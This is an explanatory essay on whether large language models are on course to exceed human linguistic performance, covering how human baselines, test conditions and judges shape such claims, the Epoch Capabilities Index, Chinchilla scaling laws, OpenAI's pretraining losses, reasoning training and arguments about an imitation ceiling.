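# Are large language models on course to exceed human linguistic performance?

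## What would count as exceeding human linguistic performance?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and every current chatbot, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is built on one. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, each generation of these models has handled language better than the one before, and researchers and companies now describe some of them as matching or surpassing people. These descriptions often conflict, and much of the conflict is over what "surpassing" means. A model can outperform students but not professional translators, so comparisons with the two groups can lead to opposite conclusions even if the facts are not in dispute.

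### From predicting text to answering questions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed the network an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The average error, called the loss, is the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The error on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1/100.

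Predicting the next word well requires a good deal of grammar. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, give the example "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". To prefer "are" to "is", a model must connect the verb with "keys" across six intervening words and ignore "cabinet" right beside it. Statistical word prediction goes back to Claude Shannon's mid-twentieth-century work, and for decades it produced nonsense. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several generations of systems continue the opening "The meaning of life is". A model that counted three-word sequences in *Moby Dick* continued with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote something a person might plausibly have written.

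A pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then ask people to compare two answers to the same request and adjust the model towards the kind people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also reward many recent systems for correct answers to problems that a program can check. This has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply.

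### What speakers know and what they do

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Everyday talk about "good English" conflates the two. Performance is affected by limited memory, lapses of attention and changes of plan mid-sentence. Chomsky observed that a recording of ordinary speech is full of false starts and broken rules, but people don't conclude from these errors that the speakers are ignorant of their own language.

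His clearest cases are sentences that the rules of English permit but people cannot follow. The subject of one is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The grammar assigns this phrase a meaning just as it does a simpler one, but readers get lost because they have to hold several unfinished clauses in memory at once. Human performance therefore falls short of human competence. A machine with a larger working memory could outperform people without any knowledge of English beyond theirs.

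A claim that a system exceeds human linguistic performance is about what tests measure. People also dispute whether a system that has learned from text alone can mean or understand anything, but that is a separate question, and a system could outperform every living translator without settling it.

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic performance into two very different sets of skills. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of the language right. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is using language to get things done in the world, which requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of who did what in a story, and understanding what other people think and want. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, "Water!" can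 be a request from a thirsty traveller in a desert or a hiker's warning to a friend about a hidden stream, and the rules of grammar don't determine which is meant.

The case for separating formal from functional competence comes from research on the brain. Scans show a network of regions that responds when people read, listen to or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Language models may not have a similar division, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats this as an open research question. Mahowald and colleagues do not use "competence" as Chomsky did in 1965, in contrast with performance, because the two are often hard to separate in both people and models. They judged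 that the models of 2023 and early 2024 had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Several generations of models have appeared since.

The division affects what "exceed" can mean. Chomsky held that any test of grammar must be judged against the intuitions of native speakers, because there is no other standard for it to meet. If so, no system can have a better command of English grammar than the community of English speakers. It can surpass them only by making fewer slips, keeping track of longer sentences or handling more languages. Functional skill has no such limit. Some people explain, persuade and translate far better than others, and a machine could in principle do so better than all of them.

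### Four things a claim has to fix

The claim that a model exceeds humans at language is neither true nor false until someone specifies the task, the comparison group, the conditions and the judge.

The task is the easiest to overlook, because the single word "language" covers many abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, does not include language as one of its ten faculties of the mind. It divides language among several of them: reading comprehension falls under perception, grammatical correctness and word choice under generation, picking up a new language under learning, and much of what conversation requires under social cognition. A system may be better than people at some of these and worse at others, and there is no agreed way to weight the results into a single score.

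The human baseline is the measured score of a specified comparison group on the same task as the model. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then report the result as "human level". Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise find that many "super-human" claims rest on baselines too loose or too poorly documented to support them. Calling the group "experts" does not help much by itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state how many people took part and what qualified them, because outsiders cannot interpret a comparison with experts without knowing which kind. The same holds for language,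 since novelists, court interpreters and professors of linguistics are all experts but are good at different things.

Romero and colleagues propose to measure everything against the world's population. They give each task a difficulty level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all living people who would succeed at it and B sets the size of a step. With B at 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and one that a person in a thousand can do is at level 3. The scale keeps its resolution at the top, where percentiles bunch together. Its weakness is that nobody has tested the whole world, so they estimate p by asking a language model to extrapolate from the people who did take a test, using what is known of their age, schooling and country. The errors were low on the samples where they could check this method, but those checks extrapolated from subgroups to full samples, not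 to the world's population.

Test conditions can change whether models or people do better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes tests in which a model must pick the right form of each verb in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-2 and a similar model, RoBERTa, fell below chance on such sentences, which people generally handle better. Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the human subjects had received instructions but the models had not. He put two example sentences before each test item, which still gave the models less information than the people had received. The smaller of his two models then did at least as well as humans, and the larger one beat them on almost every structure. Lampinen also used newer and bigger models than Lakretz and colleagues did, so the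 examples may not explain the whole reversal, though both of his models improved markedly when he increased the number of examples from two to eight.

The conditions of a comparison also include time, tools and cost. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work from the same instructions with the same access to outside tools. They also want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts. They admit this is awkward, because a system's measured ability then depends on its tools, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. They treat speed as a separate measurement. That seems right for language, because a model finishes in seconds what takes a person an afternoon, and counting speed as part of quality would decide most comparisons before anyone had read the texts.

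The last element is the judge, which may be an answer key, a panel of readers, a formula, or another language model (an LLM judge). In a pairwise preference test, a judge sees two texts and picks the better one, ideally without knowing who wrote which. Even an answer key reflects someone's opinion. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks and found that their answers matched the official key only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as "unsupportive", but participants on average rated it moderately supportive. A model that had learned to reproduce that key would score far above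 the human baseline by disagreeing with most humans. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective matters such as irony, humour and morality, so the figure does not apply to grammar, but much of what people value in language is similarly subjective.

### A ladder of claims

Scales of this kind already exist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with human-level ability across most mental tasks. Google DeepMind published one, Levels of AGI, in 2023. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead takes a "well-educated adult" as its standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human for AGI and reserves "superintelligence"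 for systems that surpass people across virtually all tasks and domains, so a machine that is superhuman at only one thing does not qualify. Applying the same idea to language gives five claims of increasing strength.

| Claim | Comparison group | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with the average adult | Ordinary adult speakers of the language | No detectable difference on a stated task, in a test large enough to detect one |
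| Superiority to the average adult | Ordinary adult speakers of the language | A lead over the typical score that chance cannot explain |
| Superiority to typical professionals | People who do the task for a living | A lead over the typical professional working under normal conditions |
| Superiority to the best | The strongest living practitioners | A consistent lead in the eyes of judges who can tell excellent work from good work |
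| Superiority across all tasks and languages | The strongest practitioners of each task in each language | The same result everywhere, including languages with little digital text |

Parity is the easiest claim to make by accident, even though it looks the most modest, because a small test detects few differences. With 100 pairwise comparisons, the margin of error on a preference rate is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, so the test will usually miss a real human advantage of 55 to 45. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about three points.

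Superiority to the best humans is hard to test for a different reason. There are few such people, they disagree about one another's work, and few others can rank them. Burnell and colleagues face a similar problem when they consider requiring a system to match the top scorer in a human sample. They settle for the 99th percentile because it is difficult to put an error bar on a maximum.

The claim that models exceed humans on all tasks and in all languages is much harder to establish, because a single counterexample would refute it. Mahowald and colleagues caution that models work best in languages with vast amounts of text, which most languages lack. They add that success in English may not extend to signed languages or to languages with very different structures.

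A system can also perform at different human levels on different tasks. It might summarise reports better than professionals do but understand hints less well than a ten-year-old does. A claim that a model is at professional level should therefore specify the task.

### One news article

Suppose a system translates an 800-word German news report into English, and someone asks whether it has outperformed humans.

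Whether a system that translates German into English exceeds human performance depends on which people it is compared with, even when its translation is the same. A clumsy system still outperforms the average adult in Britain or the United States, because most adults there cannot read German, so outperforming them is almost no evidence of quality. Adults who speak both languages well are a much harder comparison, though many of them have never translated anything for publication. The system may or may not outperform a professional translator with experience in news, and it is less likely to outperform the few translators whom other translators admire.

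Even when the comparison is always with professionals, the result depends on their working conditions. A translator with one hour and no reference works is a weaker opponent than the same translator with a day, a dictionary, a colleague to read the draft and the chance to call the reporter. If both translations must cost the same, the few cents spent on the machine's would buy less than a minute of a professional's time, and the machine would win by default. Publishers may care about that result, but it reflects a difference in price rather than in linguistic performance.

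Whether a system's translation from German seems better than a person's can depend on who judges it. Readers who know only English will tend to choose the version that reads more smoothly, and they can't tell that it has turned "did not rule out" into "ruled out", an error that a bilingual editor will notice when checking it line by line against the German. A formula that scores a translation by its similarity to one reference version cannot show that a system has surpassed the person who wrote the reference, because it counts every improvement on the reference's wording as a departure from it.

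The same task name can also cover different tasks. "Translating news" might mean translating this report, a satirical column full of puns, or a report in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on. A company could truthfully claim superhuman translation by citing the results with bilingual adults, the one-hour limit and English-only readers, while a translators' association could truthfully deny it by citing the editor's findings.

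### The baseline in one current framework

The framework from Burnell and colleagues is recent, comes from a leading developer and is more explicit about its comparison group than most. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of that sample it outperforms. They want a broad sample to capture the range of human ability, and they require schooling because many real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people acquire through it.

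This bar is higher than the world-population standard of Romero and colleagues, which includes people with little schooling and people in cognitive decline. It is much lower than a professional standard, though the gap varies by skill. Nearly everyone in such a sample reads, converses and tells stories daily, so outperforming 99% of them at following a conversation would be a serious achievement. But if one adult in a thousand translates for a living, a sample of 1,000 contains about one translator, and a system can reach the 99th percentile in translation by beating 990 people, nearly all of whom have never done the job. A 99th-percentile score in specialised language work therefore doesn't show that a system is better than people who are good at that work. Burnell and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They note that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human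 ability, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a 99th-percentile profile.

The framework also sets a lower standard for language in particular. A system needs to master only one language to demonstrate reading or listening comprehension, and knowing others counts as memory. This is fair to people, most of whom would fail a stricter rule, but it means that a system could reach the top of the comprehension scale with English alone.

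### Average quality and reliability

All the comparisons so far treat performance as a single typical value, which hides how often serious errors occur. Readers might prefer a system's translations to a professional's in 60 pairs out of 100, while in two of the other 40 the system has reversed who sued whom. The system is better on average, but a newspaper might still reasonably refuse to use it. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of articles and a newsroom runs 100 of them a day, the chance of a day without any such error is about 37%.

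Reliability has to be measured separately, over repeated attempts. Burnell and colleagues warn that generative systems, whose output is partly random, can produce "wildly different results" when given the same task several times. Mahowald and colleagues also cite evidence that rewording a question can change a model's answer. A test that records one attempt per item, or the best of several, will miss both problems.

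People also tire, misread and skip lines, so a fair comparison must count a professional's serious errors on the same texts. But models and people differ in the kinds of errors they make as well as the number. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also go wrong where people do. Mahowald and colleagues quote a model's output from an earlier study: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." A tired writer might misspell "Arthur", but no fluent speaker would contradict themselves like this in consecutive sentences. Current models may rarely make such crude errors. Even so, the rare ones do more harm than their frequency suggests, because editors have learned where human writers go wrong and don't think to check elsewhere.

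## How much have language models improved since GPT-4, and why?

Average scores have risen steeply since GPT-4, and most of the rise came after the spring of 2024. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4, and released the full version that December. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more flagship releases: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th.

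No single test covers the whole range from GPT-4 to the newest models. Tests that were hard for GPT-4 are now too easy to distinguish between the newest models, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on the tests that can. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests into one score.

### One score from 41 benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the index, and Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Few models have taken all 41 tests, but enough have taken some of the same ones for Epoch AI to work out which tests are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark, which in slightly different letters is:

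expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and d is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope s sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical program estimates all three quantities together from the test results alone, without using models' release dates or training details. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

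Two of the benchmarks show what a gain on the index means in practice. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. The last two columns below are the formula's predictions, not measured results.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
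| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 2% | 17% |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 142 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 99% | 84% |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166, and another Epoch AI page puts it at 167. Such small differences are normal because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in.

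Growth sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best available score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Its later estimate, using data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. How much to conclude from the speed-up is debatable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, described the growth in estimated capabilities as linear. According to *General capability*, the size of each step also depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

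### How much of the index is about language

The index can rise without models getting better at language. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the underlying benchmarks into five clusters: coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own. All five require reading, but only the writing cluster is about language itself. That cluster's share of the index isn't fixed, because the fitting procedure gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The index also includes some older tests of language understanding. In HellaSwag a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande it works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Leading models now score so high on these tests that the results barely affect how those models rank.

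Epoch AI leaves out pairwise preference tests, the usual way of judging prose and conversation. Its formula requires scores between 0 and 1, but evaluators convert the results of these tests into Elo ratings, as in chess.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for language. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, at 167, despite a lower overall score. The six points between Astra's two results equal about five months of progress at the current rate. A gap of that size could exist for language too, in either direction, and the overall score would not show it.

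The index also has no built-in human baseline. Epoch AI notes that it reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human tiers to a similar scale, but calls ranking people and machines on one scale "arguably quite objectionable", because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It therefore also estimates four abilities separately. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two at the top of the index in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

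Early opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate how much a model's general capability and its skill with language can differ. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a critical review, says the model solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wants, which is a basic part of functional linguistic competence. OpenAI describes the model's writing as more direct and specific, with less filler, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). One account is a reviewer's impression and the other comes from the company selling the model, and the index can't show which is more accurate.

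### Larger pretraining

Developers have improved models in three ways since GPT-4: by enlarging pretraining, by adding reinforcement learning afterwards, and by letting models do more computation on each answer. Enlarging pretraining is the oldest of these methods, and it has the best-developed theory. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with its help, and have since carried it into other fields, as *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) does for simulations of molecules. The formula is:

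L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The term A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows. Likewise, B/D^β is the part due to the limited amount of training text, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the amount of text grows. E is the loss that would remain if the model and its training text were both infinitely large.

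Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849 = 1.69 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.917

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the two shrinking terms fall to 0.039 and 0.074:

L = 1.69 + 0.039 + 0.074 ≈ 1.803

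Training a model takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model takes about 100 times as much to train, and its loss is only 6% lower. However, small differences in loss compound over a text. A model with a loss of 1.917 typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14.7%, compared with 16.5% at a loss of 1.803. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, the larger model assigns the actual wording about ten times the probability that the smaller one does.

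E is above zero because nobody could predict text perfectly, even with complete command of the language. Almost every writer would follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but a reader who doesn't know the family can only guess what follows "My sister's name is", and scaling a model doesn't change that. E is the average of this uncertainty over all the text, so it differs between novels and computer code, and it depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. It is a limit on prediction, so a model close to it could still get better at translating or explaining.

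The original constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the formula to 240 of the training runs and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The new values of E and β differ from the originals by more than chance can explain. The corrected constants change the calculation as follows.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
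|---|---|---|
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.917 | 1.974 |
| Loss with ten times both | 1.803 | 1.886 |
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |

In both versions, scaling helps, but each further step helps less. Their floors differ by about 0.13, which is more than the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The original formula puts the larger model's loss below the corrected floor. Researchers are still revising the formula itself. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new form. When both forms were fitted to only part of the set of training runs, the new one's error on the most distant extrapolations was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. With the full set, the errors were nearly equal.

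Better text and better model designs have also improved pretraining at any given model size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one publicly available training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the computing power needed for the same test results by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These proportions may be different for leading models, because the largest runs used about 60,000 times less computing power than Chinchilla and the tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Still, the result suggests that token counts don't capture much of what changed. It also matters because the stock of human text is limited, so developers cannot increase D indefinitely.

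### What OpenAI's own losses show

Better pretraining seems to explain surprisingly little of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models after pretraining alone (Pachocki, November 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the loss has since fallen below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the series for METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

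*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Yet GPT-5, released during this flat period, scores 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. If the losses are a fair guide, most of that gain came from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

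These losses may not be a fair guide. OpenAI measured them on a small sample of its own computer code, so they don't directly measure how well the models predict English prose. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out.

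The sudden fall in 2026 has at least two explanations. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems helping with the work. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and is a poor guide to the long-run rate.

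Pretraining still mattered in the years when the loss hardly moved. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model use it. Better post-training can bring out abilities that pretraining had already made possible.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Post-training used to be a small finishing step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models. During training, a reasoning model attempts the same problem many times, and its parameters are adjusted to make the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely. This method works best when a program can check the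 answer, which is easier for a proof or a piece of software than for an essay.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth as much pretraining. For example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training would perform no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the estimate varies between benchmarks. The saving also helps explain why most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Post-training was so cheap that developers could increase spending on it many times over before it became a large share of the total cost, but that rapid growth cannot continue once post-training takes up most of the budget.

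Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer. A model performs roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so 5,000 tokens of working followed by a 200-token answer take about 26 times as much computation as the answer alone. The working is useful because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can store an intermediate result and try another approach if that result conflicts with something. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system that chooses automatically between a quick reply and longer reasoning. According to TecAdmin, users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2.

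Comparing a single model at different effort settings gives a rough idea of how much the extra computation improves performance. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 at maximum effort on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that it scores 62 one setting lower, level with its closest rivals. The parameters are the same at both settings, so the three-point difference comes entirely from the model working for longer.

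The scaling law does not capture this kind of progress. In a list of the measure's limits, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki acknowledges that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its loss.

### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

The best way to find out which method helped language most would be to give one copy of a pretrained model more pretraining and another more reinforcement learning, then compare their translations, stories and conversations. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the closest public approximation. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pretraining and did not train it as a reasoning model. GPT-5, released six months later, probably used less total training compute, according to Epoch AI, but much more reinforcement learning.

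GPT-4.5 was pretrained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and it performed as well as expected from that increase or slightly better. The expectation comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. The paper used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which were released within eight months and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

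GPT-4.5's advantages were mostly in language. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that early testers found conversation with it more natural, and credits it with broader knowledge and a better grasp of users' intent. *On GPT-4.5*, an independent review, largely agrees. It praises the model's verbal intelligence, its adaptation to context and "a kind of abstract writing skill", but recommends using something else for reasoning or code. GPT-4.5 later passed a version of the Turing test. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI treated pretraining and reasoning as separate routes to better models and linked reasoning to complex problems in science, mathematics and logic.

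GPT-4.5's weak point was coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this a disaster. GPT-4.5 was also expensive. According to the technical notes *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for it as for GPT-4o per token read, and 10 times as much per token written. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search, among other things.

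The comparison suggests that larger pretraining did more for conversation, style and breadth of knowledge, while reinforcement learning and letting models work longer did more for mathematics and code. The evidence is much stronger for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked against a key and the gains are large and easy to measure. The evidence for conversation, style and knowledge comes from a developer's account of its own product and reviewers' impressions. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of the two approaches, because GPT-4.5 had some post-training and GPT-5 came with newer data and methods. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 was its best model at writing too, so reasoning training did not prevent progress there. It may also help with language tasks that resemble problem-solving, such as checking a translation line by line or keeping track of who knows what in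 a long story.

If this reading is right, the ECI overstates how much the models' language improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the 24-point gain came mostly from methods that favour mathematics and code. The reading also implies that language should have improved faster since February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall again. OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra's writing fits that expectation, but the review that found the model poor at understanding requests does not.

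## Can a model trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it?

All the progress since GPT-4 builds on pretraining, which rewards a model for matching text that people wrote. A model that matched human writing perfectly would write exactly as well as humans do, and pretraining would not push it any further, because every departure from the human text counts as an error. This is the imitation argument, and the limit it suggests is the imitation ceiling.

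In one simple case, a model provably cannot be expected to outscore the best of the experts it learns from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine a group of experts, each equally likely to answer any given question, and a model that learns from unlimited examples of their answers. Training makes the model's probabilities match the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model then picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, its expected score is the average of theirs. With three experts who would score 50, 60 and 70, the model's expected score is 60, which is higher than only the weakest expert's.

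The theorem assumes that the model picks answers at random in this way, that strong and weak sources are equally likely to address any question, and that training stops at imitation. Chatbots violate all three assumptions to some degree. A separate objection is that a model that could imitate everyone would already be doing more than any one person can.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

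Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The person who compiled the list only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is much harder. In a milder case, a detective novelist knows from the start who the murderer is, but a predictor has to work it out from the clues. A scientific paper may report in one line a result that took a year of experiments, which the predictor has to anticipate without running them. The predictor must also be able to predict every kind of author, including chemists, poets and children.

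This shows that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but not that a model will surpass that level. A model can lower its loss for a long time by improving on easier tokens and still be unable to factor large numbers.

People are poor at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess random passages of web text one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. Their average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3 reached 56% on the same collection of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses each and still scored between 26% and 32%.

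Part of the gap came from the format, because people don't normally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, though they could not tell how much of this came from dropping rare names. In a second experiment, they tested probabilities instead of single guesses. Participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2, and gave the odds that each was real. The researchers used these odds to estimate human perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that some of this probably reflects how bad people are at stating odds. But these models were small even in 2022, and newer ones have lower losses, as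 the scaling laws predict, so the human disadvantage is probably larger now.

Reading studies support the same conclusion. People slow down at words they don't expect, and psychologists measure this by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal each word. If a model's predictions resembled a reader's, people should slow down at the words the model considered improbable. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then, models that predict text better have explained reading times worse. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that models now predict words so much better than readers do that they give high probabilities to words that still surprise people.

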